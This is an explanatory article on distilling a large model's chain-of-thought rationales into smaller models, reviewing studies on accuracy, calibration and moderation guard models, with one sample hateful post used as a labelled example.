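# Distilling chain-of-thought rationales into smaller models: effects on accuracy and explanation quality before and after reinforcement learning

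## How is a teacher model's reasoning turned into training data for a smaller model?

Rationale distillation trains a small language model on reasoning that a larger model has written. The larger model, the *teacher*, writes out the steps from each training example to its answer. The smaller model, the *student*, trains on those texts until it produces similar ones for new inputs. The main appeal is that small models are cheap to run, but when the method appeared in 2022, asking a model to reason step by step seemed to help only models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Older forms of distillation train the student to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible answer. Rationale distillation needs only the teacher's text, so it also works with a commercial teacher that returns nothing else.

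Take a content-moderation task in which a model has to label posts as hateful or not hateful. One post reads: "New neighbours from you-know-where. Time to get a bigger lock." The correct label is hateful. A teacher might write this *rationale*, the term for teacher-written reasoning that serves as a training target:

> The post never names a group, but "you-know-where" refers to the neighbours' country of origin. A bigger lock protects against burglars, and the writer gives no other reason to expect burglary. The joke works only if people from that country are thieves, so it attacks people for their national origin.

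A moderator has little use for the full reasoning, so the *explanation*, the justification a reader gets with the label, can be a single line, such as "The post implies that the new neighbours are thieves because of where they come from." The *reasoning trace* is the reasoning that the trained student writes before it gives a label or answer.

### The early versions

Training classifiers on reasons is older than large language models. In 2007 Zaidan and colleagues had human annotators highlight the passages that supported their labels. Around 2022 large models became good enough to write the reasons themselves. Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) fine-tuned small models on a large model's step-by-step answers, and Magister and colleagues (2022) also found that small models could benefit from such answers. *Distilling Step-by-Step* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) trained the small model to write the rationale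 and give the label as two separate tasks.

In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) used a distillation pipeline that later work still follows. They wrote about ten worked examples by hand for each task to show the teacher the format. The teacher, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, then produced 30 rationales for every training question, each ending in an answer. The researchers discarded the rationales that ended in a wrong answer and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter student on the rest. They used *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability a model assigns to a target text. Their baseline was *label-only fine-tuning*, the same training with the rationale removed. The tests were three sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

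| What the student trained on | CommonsenseQA | QuaRel | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | 63.0 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| One rationale per question, with label | 68.2 | 71.2 | 50.0 |
| Correct ones among 30 sampled rationales, with label | 67.0 | 83.8 | 67.0 |

Rationales helped on all three tests once there were enough of them. With only one per question, the student scored ten points lower on OpenBookQA than a student trained on labels alone. The gain of almost 25 points on QuaRel may be inflated by an odd baseline. The label-only student trained on correct labels did worse there than one trained on the teacher's partly wrong labels, which scored 65.6. Measured from 65.6, the gain is 18 points, which is still large.

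On film reviews that annotators had minimally edited, usually to flip the correct label, the student trained with rationales scored 92.0 per cent and the label-only student 81.6. On the ordinary test, the label-only student was slightly ahead, with 96.1 per cent against 95.5. Crowdworkers preferred the distilled student's reasoning to the untrained student's in 59 per cent of 900 pairs, and had no clear preference between the distilled student's reasoning and that of a GPT-3 model a hundred times its size. However, Li and colleagues saw many reasoning traces that looked promising but ended in a wrong answer.

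### With or without the correct label

That pipeline left the correct answers out of the teacher's prompt and used them only to check its responses afterwards, a method called *rejection sampling*. The alternative is to put the correct answer in the prompt and ask for reasoning that leads to it.

Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, used the second method for hateful and propagandistic memes. They gave their teacher, GPT-4.1, the image, its text, the annotation guidelines and the correct labels, including fine-grained ones such as the type of group attacked. They instructed it to reason independently and not to copy or paraphrase the reference explanations. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) prints a prompt of this kind in full. The teacher gets a passage, a question, a candidate answer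 and the correct verdict, and must justify the verdict in two to five sentences without writing "yes", "no", "true", "false" or a synonym.

This way, every example can get a rationale, including the hard ones. Banning the word "yes" keeps the label out of the text, but the teacher still writes reasons to fit a conclusion it was given. If an annotator had mistakenly marked the post about the neighbours as not hateful, the teacher could easily write a fluent rationale saying that the post names no group and that locks are an ordinary household purchase. The student would then train on that rationale as if it were sound.

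*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested whether a teacher would justify a wrong label by replacing the correct answer in its prompt with a random wrong one. The teacher's reasoning arrived at that wrong answer four to five times as often as the reasoning of a teacher with no answer in its prompt. In some traces, the teacher argued for the wrong option and then "ruled out" the others, including the correct one. Students also gained far less from the teacher that was given the answer (0.3 points on mathematics, compared with 8.1 from the better teacher). This second result applies less well to training on finished rationales, because the students learned by matching the teacher's word-by-word probabilities and the better teacher also had a specially trained prompt.

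Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, give a more general argument against showing the teacher the label. They point out that a student can reproduce a text only from information in its own input. If the teacher saw the label, some of its steps may depend on it, and the student won't have it at test time. Liu and Wang trained small models to judge which of two chatbot responses is better. Their teacher scored each response separately, without knowing which one people had preferred, and they used the preference only to decide whether to keep the example. They kept 73.2 per cent of 41,388 examples. In about three quarters of the rejected examples, the teacher had given a higher score to the response people had not preferred.

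The other quarter of the data, which the filter discards, probably consists mostly of hard cases. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call the result a "teacher ceiling" in *HEAL*. They let a 32-billion-parameter teacher try each problem from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition 64 times, and it never solved about 13 per cent of the hard problems, which is only a handful because the competition has 30 problems in total. A student trained on the surviving rationales gets no practice on those problems. In moderation, the filter is likely to remove allusive posts like the one about the neighbours. If the teacher reads that post as a remark about home security every time, the filter drops it, and open slurs make up more of the remaining hateful posts. If the teacher's errors fall mainly on hateful posts, the filter also makes the hateful class rarer.

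The label check is also weaker in classification than in mathematics. A bad derivation seldom reaches the right number by luck, but a random guess between two labels is right half the time. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists stronger checks for other domains, where a compiler can test code or a knowledge base can test factual claims. Neither check is available for hate speech. *SPAR-Hate* (2026), which distils analyses of hateful text in two languages, partly makes up for this by filtering on disagreement within the teacher's own output. Three prompted roles each propose an analysis, and a final step settles the conflicts. Of 3,739 examples, the strict set kept 2,221, and a version with a looser limit on conflict kept 3,194. Strict filtering again leaves less data, and the discarded examples are probably the more contested ones.

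Zhang and colleagues keep the start of the teacher's failed attempt at a problem and add a hint. A program finds the step in the first third of the attempt where the teacher's uncertainty about its next words rises most, goes back one step and supplies the hint there. A hinted teacher may force its reasoning towards the known answer (their example is "Since the reference answer is 36, the Final Answer is 36"), so a filter looks for steps that are surprising in themselves but leave the answer almost certain. It deletes roughly the worst fifth of the repaired rationales. This method keeps more of the hard problems, but the filter measures how abrupt the steps are, so a smooth justification worked backwards from the answer could pass it.

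### Choosing which rationales to keep

*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) describes the general pipeline as sampling several rationales for each problem, processing them, and fine-tuning the student on the results. Methods differ mainly in the processing step. The simplest method keeps rationales whose final label is correct, but it doesn't determine which of those are worth training on.

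Li and colleagues found that much of the gain came from using many rationales per question. Increasing the number from one to 30 raised accuracy, but increasing it to 50 added almost nothing. They then cut the collection to about five per question in four ways: at random, for diversity, by the probability the teacher assigned to the text, and by keeping more rationales for open-ended questions. Selecting for diversity worked well, but random selection was hard to beat, and none of the reduced sets came close to the full one.

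Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion with a method called MoRSD, which keeps only three rationales per question. It works in three steps. The first removes enough wrong-answer rationales to bring the collection up to a chosen accuracy, without necessarily removing all of them. The second compares rationales by their overlapping three-word sequences and deletes one of the most similar pair, again and again, until six remain. The third keeps the three with the lowest *rationale difficulty*:

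$$\text{RD}(r) = \frac{\text{PPL}(a \mid q, r)}{\text{PPL}(a \mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $r$ the rationale, $a$ the correct answer, and PPL the student's perplexity, which is higher for text to which the student assigns lower probability. For an answer of one token (a word or piece of a word), perplexity is one divided by the probability. If the student gives "hateful" a probability of 0.5 from the post alone and 0.8 when the rationale is added, the perplexities are 2 and 1.25, and the rationale difficulty is 0.625. A value below 1 means that the rationale raised the student's probability for the correct answer. This measure differs from the earlier filters mainly in using the student's own predictions, which may be why selection helped here but hardly did before. The two sets of experiments also differ in teacher, student and tasks, so the disagreement between their results is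 not settled.

Yan and colleagues report an average improvement of 4.6 per cent over their baseline. Their results from testing each step separately are more mixed than their summary of them. Without the accuracy step, a student model with 60 million parameters fell from 9.2 to 5.9 per cent on a set of one-equation word problems, a difference of five of the 152 test questions. Removing the same step raised the score by seven points on a task about tracking shuffled objects. Removing the diversity step made no difference on three of the seven tests.

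Yan and colleagues' finding about wrong answers is more useful for classification. A rationale that led the teacher to the wrong answer can stay in the training set if it still makes the correct answer more probable for the student, provided that the correct answer replaces the teacher's. Keeping such rationales did slightly better than using only correct ones, by 0.5 to 1.3 points on four tests. Training on the teacher's own answers lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.5 points. Yan and colleagues partly concede that rationale difficulty may not track logical soundness. A rationale that only states the label, for example, would score very well.

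### What the loss counts

SFT adjusts the student to reduce a *loss*, a number that is large when the student finds the target text improbable. For a post $x$ with rationale $r$ and label $a$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|r|} \log p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t}) \;-\; \sum_{k=1}^{|a|} \log p_\theta(a_k \mid x, r, a_{<k})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the student's parameters and $r_{<t}$ for the part of the rationale before token $t$. The first sum runs over the rationale and the second over the label. Label-only fine-tuning keeps the second sum and deletes $r$ from it.

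Every token has the same weight in the loss, so a long rationale counts for more than a short label. The rationale about the neighbours has 53 words and its label has one, and realistic cases are more unbalanced. If a rationale has 150 tokens with an average loss of 0.5 each, and the student gives the correct one-token label a probability of one half, the rationale contributes 75 to the loss and the label 0.69. The label then makes up less than one per cent of the total, although the student is only guessing at it. Kmainasi and colleagues likewise criticise SFT on memes for treating all tokens alike, whatever their function, which gives little control over the balance between a correct label and a good explanation.

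A rationale's share of the tokens doesn't exactly measure its influence on training, because many of its words are easy to predict and soon add almost nothing to the loss, and learning to write the rationale may also help the model predict the label. Still, some researchers have tried to give the answer more weight. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SFTKey that computes the loss only on the answer tokens, leaving out the rationale.

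The second sum creates another difficulty. During training, the student predicts the label after reading the teacher's rationale. At test time it has to predict the label from its own trace, which may contain a kind of mistake that never appeared in the teacher's rationales.

### What the student writes first

The rationale can come before or after the label, and a system with a separate explanation must also include it in the sequence. The table shows three orders for the post about the neighbours.

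| Order | Target text | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale, then label | The 53 words of reasoning, then "hateful" | Both, or the label alone |
| Label, then rationale | "Hateful", then the reasoning | The label at once; the rest is optional |
| Private trace, then label, then explanation | The reasoning between hidden markers, then "hateful", then the one-line explanation | The label and the explanation |

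Chen and colleagues find that the first order is by far the most common. It requires the student to write the reasoning before the label, whereas a student trained on the second order can stop after a one-word label. Hsieh and colleagues use a fourth arrangement, a multi-task format in which an instruction at the start of the input specifies either the rationale or the label, and the student never has to write both in one output. The order a student learns can change what it gains from the rationales, even when it does not write them out.

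Kmainasi and colleagues use the third. Their students write a trace between markers that the system hides from users, then the label, then an explanation. GPT-4.1 wrote the traces. The reference explanations came from earlier work, in which GPT-4o wrote them and human annotators rated them at about 4 out of 5. For the comparison without distilled reasoning, the researchers leave the markers empty and exclude them from the loss. That student still learns to write explanations, so it is not strictly a label-only baseline.

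### Accuracy and macro-F1

*Accuracy* is the share of examples that a model labels correctly. It misleads when one class is much larger than the others. If 10 of 100 posts are hateful, a classifier that labels every post as not hateful is 90 per cent accurate but useless. A second classifier that finds 7 of the 10 hateful posts and wrongly flags 10 harmless ones is only 87 per cent accurate.

*Macro-F1* reverses the ranking of these two classifiers. It is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class, so the ten hateful posts count for as much as the ninety others. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either one is low. Precision is the share of posts given a label that belong to that class, and recall is the share of posts in the class that the model finds. The second classifier has a precision of 7 in 17 and a recall of 7 in 10 on hateful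 posts, for an F1 of 0.52. Its F1 on harmless posts is 0.92, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.72. The first classifier has an F1 of 0 on hateful posts and 0.95 on harmless ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.47.

ArMeme, a set of Arabic memes with four labels, has 1,134 test examples, of which 746 are labelled "not propaganda". One of the image classifiers that Kmainasi and colleagues trained on it reached 65.8 per cent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.198, exactly the scores a program would get by answering "not propaganda" every time.

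### The stage that may follow

Many projects use SFT as a *warm-up* for *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the student trains on its own outputs. The student writes one or more answers to each post, and a scoring rule gives each answer a numerical reward. An answer earns reward for the correct label, for the right format, and sometimes for an explanation that resembles a reference text. Training then makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Kmainasi and colleagues use a version called GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same input. At this stage the student no longer imitates a teacher's rationale, and the label's share of the training signal no longer depends on the label's length, because the designers of the reward choose how much a correct label counts.

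## Does training on rationales make a smaller model more accurate than training on labels alone?

Training a smaller model on rationales makes it much more accurate on arithmetic than training it on labels alone. On most classification tasks, accuracy rises slightly, stays the same or falls when the two models differ only in whether their training text included rationales. Many reported gains come from comparisons in which the model, the data or the amount of training also differed.

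### Eighteen tasks with one student

*Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on 18 datasets, including arithmetic word problems, commonsense questions, sentiment, news topics, paraphrases and word meanings. The student model was Llama-2-7B. GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales without seeing the correct answers. The researchers gave it up to ten tries at each example, kept only rationales that ended in the correct answer, and collected 20,000 examples per dataset. They trained one copy of the student on the rationale followed by the answer, and another, with the same settings, on the answer alone. At test time, each copy answered every question ten times and was scored on its most frequent answer.

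Training on rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four arithmetic datasets, including 50.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It also helped on two sets of school science questions. But it lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 datasets. The drop was 9.2 points on Quora question pairs, where the student decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and a negligible 0.2 points on a set of product reviews.

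Part of the Quora loss came from the training settings. When Zhu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, the loss shrank to 4.7 points. They also tried other student models, stronger teachers such as GPT-4o-mini, and prompts written by other people. Rationales still hurt some tasks each time, although these checks covered only some of the datasets.

A student that writes a rationale before answering generates more text, which gives it more computation. To separate this effect from that of the reasoning, the researchers replaced each rationale with 32 to 55 meaningless placeholder tokens. On three datasets where real rationales had lowered accuracy, the student with placeholders did about as well as the label-only student, so the drop came from the content of the rationales.

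GPT-4o judged 359 of 360 sampled rationales helpful, and a human checker judged the remaining one helpful too. But the researchers also read 100 cases that the student trained with rationales got wrong and the label-only student got right. In 57 of them the student's reasoning was illogical, in 18 it missed the point, and in 23 it did little more than repeat the question. One example asked what position Willie Davis played in baseball. The student reasoned that the question was about a position and labeled it "entity", but the dataset's label is "human being", apparently because it groups a person's role with the person. A label-only student can learn such a convention from thousands of examples, while reasoning that looks sensible leads to a different label. Moderation guidelines contain many conventions of this kind, such as whether a slur inside a quotation counts as hateful.

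### Calibration and difficulty

Moderators also need to know which labels are doubtful, so that a person can check them. A model is well *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right: of the posts it labels with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent should have the correct label. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures the mismatch:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

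Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between accuracy and mean confidence across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Suppose a student labels 60 posts with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 45 right, and labels 40 more with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 24 right. Accuracy in the first group is 0.75, which is 0.15 below its confidence, and the second group has no gap. The first group holds 60% of the posts, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. Zhu and colleagues used ten groups and defined confidence as the share of the student's ten answers that agreed with its final one.

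Rationales lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on 12 of the 18 datasets. They helped most on the four arithmetic sets and the harder science questions, where ECE averaged 0.506 for the label-only students and 0.059 for the students trained with rationales. Without any fine-tuning, Llama-2 averaged 0.122 when it answered directly and 0.105 when it reasoned first, so label-only training had made the model badly overconfident. The researchers suggest that once a label-only student gives the right answer, it can reduce its loss further only by pushing that answer's probability towards one. With a rationale in the target, the answer is a small part of the loss, so this pressure is weaker.

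However, much of the improvement in calibration follows from the improvement in accuracy. If a student gives the same answer in all ten samples for every question, its confidence is always 1 and its ECE equals its error rate, so making it more accurate also improves its calibration. Across the datasets, the changes in accuracy and calibration lay close to a straight line, with a correlation of 0.97. The line suggests a modest extra benefit, because it predicts better calibration even where accuracy fell by up to about six points.

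Zhu and colleagues attribute both changes to task difficulty, which they measured in several ways. The gain in accuracy was larger on datasets where the label-only student scored lower (a correlation with a magnitude of 0.93) and where the untrained Llama-2 wrote longer rationales (0.71). It was unrelated to the length of GPT-3.5's rationales. The first correlation is partly an artefact, because the gain is the difference between the two students' scores. A low label-only score therefore makes the gain larger by definition, and a student that already scores 95 per cent can gain at most five points. The correlation with Llama-2's rationale length doesn't have this flaw, so the link to difficulty is probably real but weaker than it looks.

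Their fitted line for label-only accuracy still gives a rough rule of thumb that rationales stop helping once the label-only student reaches about 84 per cent accuracy. This assumes that a plus sign in the printed formula should be a minus, because the formula as printed predicts a gain of at least 67 points on every task.

### Two results for one moderation model

None of those 18 datasets is about harmful content, so *guard models*, which screen users' requests to a chatbot and its responses, provide more relevant evidence. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argued that a guard should reason before it gives a verdict. They gave GPT-4o about 127,000 conversations with the correct labels, had it write the steps leading to each label, and trained students of three sizes on the results. The students had to decide whether the user's request was harmful, whether the response was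 harmful, and whether the chatbot had refused. The overall score is the average F1 on these three tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100.

At one billion parameters, the student trained on rationales scored 81.01 and the student trained on labels alone scored 74.71, a gain of 6.30 points. Further training the rationale student to prefer its correct outputs to its incorrect ones on hard examples added about one point. Most of the gain from rationales came from detecting refusals, where F1 rose from 68.10 to 85.99, while the two students scored nearly the same on harmful responses. The large gain on refusals is surprising because Liu and colleagues describe that task as relatively simple. The baseline also contains an error, since the label-only student's three printed scores average 72.28, not 74.71.

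*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) repeated the comparison with tighter controls. Na trained the same base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on the same public training set (127,465 examples by Na's count), using either rationales and labels or labels alone. Both versions used the same examples, optimiser and schedule, and Na trained each three times with different random seeds. The average score was 81.35 with rationales and 81.42 without, a difference well within the variation between runs.

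| | Liu and colleagues | Na |
|---|---|---|
| Score with rationales | 81.01 | 81.35 |
| Score with labels only | 74.71 | 81.42 |
| Data for the label-only student | Four source datasets, mixed | The same examples, rationales removed |
| Passes through the rationale data | Three | One |
| Parameters trained on rationales | All | Small adapters |

The two studies report nearly identical results for the student trained on rationales, but their results for the label-only student differ by 6.7 points. Differences in the data can hardly explain this gap, since the rationale set lacks only about 2,300 of the nearly 130,000 conversations in the four source datasets. The cause is more likely a weakness in how Liu and colleagues trained their label-only baseline, particularly for refusals, though neither study identifies it. Their 6.30-point gain is therefore poor evidence that rationales help.

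Na's own set-up may put rationales at a slight disadvantage. The Llama students were trained for only one pass over the data, using *adapters*, small sets of added parameters, while the original parameters stayed fixed. Several sentences of reasoning are harder to learn than a few label words, so a short schedule could hold back the student trained on rationales more than the label-only student. But Na also tested the finished one-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues released, whose training took three passes, updated all its parameters and included the extra round on hard examples. It scored 82.05, only 0.63 points above the label-only student after a single pass. Longer training might therefore give rationales a small advantage, unless it also improved the label-only student.

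Two other models in the same study also did well without reasoning. Rationales lowered the score of T5-base, an older model with 220 million parameters, from 80.02 to 72.97. Na attributes this partly to the mismatch between the teacher's rationales and the student's own traces, and treats the result only as supporting evidence. The best score, 82.90, came from LeanGuard, a label-only *encoder* with 395 million parameters. An encoder reads the whole text at once and outputs a score for each label without generating text. LeanGuard's score shows that a small label-only model can be good enough, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rationales, because LeanGuard also differs from the Llama students in design and earlier training.

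### Does the reasoning trace change the verdict?

Na argues that rationales fail to help because the guard determines its label before it writes its rationale. Na's theoretical argument for this is that a guard produces its rationale from the input, so the rationale can't contain information about the correct label that the input lacks. Na grants that this doesn't prove much, since writing out steps could still make the label easier to compute. The argument also applies only at test time, because during training GPT-4o's rationales can add knowledge that the student doesn't have.

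Na had a reasoning guard write several new traces for each input and took the majority verdict, which differed from the original verdict on 5.08 per cent of inputs. Na also trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activations, at the point where the guard gives its verdict. The probe's confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both there and near the start of the trace.

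The resampling test is weak evidence because a guard that reasoned well would also reach the same verdict each time. A stronger test would replace the trace with one supporting the opposite label and check whether the verdict changes to match. The probe is better evidence that much of the decision is available early, but the average could be equal at both points even if some cases became more certain and others less so.

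Na also compared the guards with each one's threshold set to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of harmless items, a measurement that matters more in practice. At that setting, the encoder caught 44.8 per cent of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1 per cent. The reasoning guard's label probabilities cluster near zero and one, so they are little help in ranking doubtful cases.

Zhu and colleagues found better calibration, but they measured confidence differently, so the two results may not conflict. They counted how many of ten separately reasoned answers agreed, whereas Na used the probability of the label after a single trace. Once the model has reasoned that a post is hateful, it gives the label "hateful" a probability near 1, even if it would have reached the opposite conclusion in another trace. Sampling several traces per post might give more useful confidence scores from a reasoning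 guard, but it would take several times as much compute.

### What the LeanGuard experiments leave open

Na measured a guard's accuracy and speed, but not whether its reasoning helps the person reading it. Na accepts that an operator who needs an audit trail may still reasonably choose a guard that explains its reasoning. Liu and colleagues had already tried to measure this benefit. They showed three annotators the cases where their model disagreed with the benchmark labels, along with its predictions and explanations, and asked them to reconsider the labels. After their corrections, the eight-billion-parameter model's score rose from 84.09 to 90.98. Some of the benchmark labels surely were wrong. But the annotators reviewed only the model's apparent errors, so their corrections could hardly lower its score, and a persuasive explanation might have led them to accept a wrong verdict.

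The claim that reasoning guards are no more robust to mislabelled training data is also largely untested. The encoder was robust, scoring 80.56 with 30 per cent of its training labels corrupted, but the noise experiment didn't include a student trained on rationales. Na's conclusion mentions three-billion-parameter models, but the evidence at that size is Liu and colleagues' released model, which scored 82.50 and wasn't compared with a label-only version. Na also didn't test the effect of subsequent online RL.

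Label-only training may also fall short on images, which matters for detecting hateful memes. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) compared a label-only guard for text and images with GuardReasoner-VL, a somewhat larger guard that reasons. The label-only guard scored slightly higher on harmful responses (77.31 against 76.56) but lower on harmful requests (75.91 against 78.71). The two scored within about a point of each other on text-only requests, so most of the gap on requests came from images. New reasoning traces changed 7.8 per cent of GuardReasoner-VL's verdicts on images, but only 2.5 per cent on text.

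Na suspects that both guards are limited by their image-reading components, which stayed fixed during training. But a shared limit doesn't explain why the reasoning guard did better. The guards also have different base models, so we can't tell from this result whether training on rationales helps with images.

### When the rules come with the input

All of these guards were trained on one fixed definition of harm. But a company may write its own rules and change them often, and recent arguments for reasoning guards focus on this case. *Policy-aware* guards take the current rules as input with each message. *LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of guards that don't reason can change by up to 7.4 points when the same rules are reordered. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) also combines reasoning with rules that operators can change without retraining.

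Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) compare the two directly in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on one safety dataset, with or without rationales from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct labels, and the researchers removed rationales that mentioned them. They then tested the trained models on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies absent from the training data. Some of these policies contradict the usual rules. For example, a game studio might allow slurs in dialogue. The figures are average F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 1.

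| Student | Training | Standard benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Llama, 8B | Full rationales | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Llama, 8B | One-sentence rationales | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Gemma, 4B | Labels only | 0.807 | 0.831 |
| Gemma, 4B | Full rationales | 0.830 | 0.834 |

For Llama, training on rationales added about one point on the standard benchmarks and three on custom policies. Nearly all of the custom-policy gain came from the test with contradictory rules, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. On the other test, whose policies overlap more with the training data, F1 rose by only half a point. One-sentence rationales matched full ones on the standard benchmarks but lost most of the gain on custom policies. This would make sense if unfamiliar rules take more reasoning to apply.

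Gemma doesn't fit this account. Sreedhar and colleagues write that the same trends persist with this smaller model, particularly on custom policies, but in their results it gained 2.3 points on the standard benchmarks and only 0.3 on custom policies. Rationales helped both models on at least some tests, so it is fair to claim a benefit, but only the Llama results support the claim that the benefit lies mainly in unfamiliar rules.

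They also claim that students trained on rationales need less data. With 5,000 examples, Llama scored 0.842 on the standard benchmarks, as high as with the full set. But they report no label-only student trained on the same small samples, and Na's label-only encoder scored within a point and a half of its full-data result when trained on a quarter of the data. Further training with GRPO did not improve the students, and the best run lowered average F1 by 1.1 per cent.

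Sreedhar and colleagues then trained a Llama student on a mixture of examples, half with rationales and half with labels only, using a marker in the prompt to indicate which kind of output to give. On the standard benchmarks, the student scored 0.847 when it gave only labels, which matched its score with reasoning and beat the student trained without rationales. On custom policies, it scored 0.855 without reasoning and 0.868 with it. Training on rationales appeared to improve the student even when it didn't write them, though reasoning at test time still helped with unfamiliar rules. *DT-Guard* (2026) applies this idea in a guard that is trained on reasoning but outputs only labels.

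*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split with a guard that can switch its reasoning on or off. Switching it on raised average F1 from 89.8 to 90.0 on fixed safety benchmarks and from 86.6 to 88.2 on policies not seen in training, while average time per example rose from 2.6 to 11.6 seconds. Both settings used the same model, trained on rationales, so the comparison measures the value of writing a reasoning trace at test time but doesn't show how a guard trained only on labels would have done.

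### When to expect a gain

The case for rationales is clearest in tasks where the student has to work out intermediate results that the input doesn't state, as in arithmetic. Most moderation benchmarks seem to require less of this. Na found that a single direction in the encoder's internal representation already separated harmful from harmless items well enough that a random harmful item would score above a random harmless one about 93 per cent of the time. Na expects reasoning to help where a single direction doesn't separate the items well, for instance when a policy has several interacting conditions or the guard has to look something up.

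Rationales may or may not help a student classify the post about the new neighbours. If thousands of training posts contain similar hints about foreigners and burglary, a student trained only on labels can learn the pattern, and rationales would add little. But if a neighbourhood forum adds a rule that allows advice on preventing crime unless it blames a group, the student has to recognise the lock as crime prevention, work out whom "you-know-where" refers to, and decide whether the joke blames them. Rationales that spell out those steps are more likely to help here, especially if the training labels follow an older rule.

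To improve accuracy, the rationales have to lead to the labels that the policy requires, and there have to be enough of them, as the commonsense experiments by Li and colleagues showed. A well-tuned label-only student is cheap to train and shows how much room there is for improvement. If it already labels nearly everything correctly under the rules that will apply in use, rationales are unlikely to make it more accurate, and the reason to use them would be the explanations.

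## Why can rationales help a model that never writes them out?

Training on rationales can improve a student that outputs only labels. Sreedhar and colleagues saw this with their Llama guard, which scored as well on standard benchmarks when it gave only a label as when it reasoned first. Since the student writes no reasoning when it gives only a label, the benefit must come from how the rationales changed the model during training.

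Rationales might help a student model in four ways. The most obvious is that the student learns to reason, writing steps like the teacher's and using them to reach its answer. A rationale may also act as extra *supervision*, because it carries information about the example that the label leaves out. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) compares this to learning mathematics from a master who shows both the finished proof and how they reached the result. The other two explanations don't depend on what the additional tokens mean. Predicting more text could *regularise* training, that is, make it harder for the student to memorise its examples. Writing more tokens before the label could also give the student more computation.

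Training on rationales can help even if the rationale comes after the label. Suppose the target text for the post about the new neighbours is "hateful" followed by the rationale. When the student predicts the label, it has seen only the post. But it is also trained to predict "burglary" and "thieves" a few words later, using the same internal representation of the post. If that representation comes to link the lock with burglary, the student can use the link to predict the label too. At test time, the developer can stop the output after the label and keep the benefit.

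The accounts therefore make different predictions. If the benefit comes from reasoning or extra computation, the text must come before the label. If it comes from supervision, it should depend on the words but not on their position. If it comes from regularisation, almost any words should work.

### Moving and scrambling the rationale

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, tested these predictions on three students, each with fewer than three billion parameters: GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B. They used CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and QuaRel, the same commonsense questions that Li and colleagues used. Given the correct answers, the teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote rationales that averaged 36 tokens. The table gives Gemma-2B's accuracy in per cent.

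| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 68.53 | 58.15 | 73.39 |
| Rationale, then label | 70.61 | 65.85 | 74.90 |
| Label, then rationale | 72.64 | 68.93 | 78.16 |
| Shuffled rationale, then label | 25.80 | 35.17 | 20.52 |
| Label, then shuffled rationale | 71.13 | 67.28 | 76.50 |
| Label, then 15 key tokens | 73.85 | 68.13 | 79.03 |
| Label, then 15 words similar to the label | 69.10 | 58.86 | 72.12 |

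Every student scored higher on every dataset when the label came first, by 0.6 to 9 points, so the students didn't need to write any reasoning before answering. GPT-2's results call for some caution, because its three label-only scores are within about 0.1 points of those Li and colleagues reported for a different model. But the other two students show the same pattern.

The comparison is a weaker test of reasoning than it looks. One of the rationales that Wadhwa and colleagues print begins "The answer is B because". A student model that learns to write rationales like this gives its answer in the fourth word, even when the label comes after the rationale. Rationales that ended with their conclusion might have done better when placed before the label.

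Shuffling the words of each rationale had little effect when the rationale came after the label, but sharply lowered accuracy when it came before. QuaRel questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, yet Gemma scored 20.52 when trained with shuffled rationales before the label. It must often have failed to give a valid answer, so the drop reflects trouble finishing the output more than the loss of coherent reasoning. When the rationale came after the label, shuffling lowered all nine scores, but by no more than three points and usually by less than two. Coherent reasoning probably adds a little, but most of the gain remains without it.

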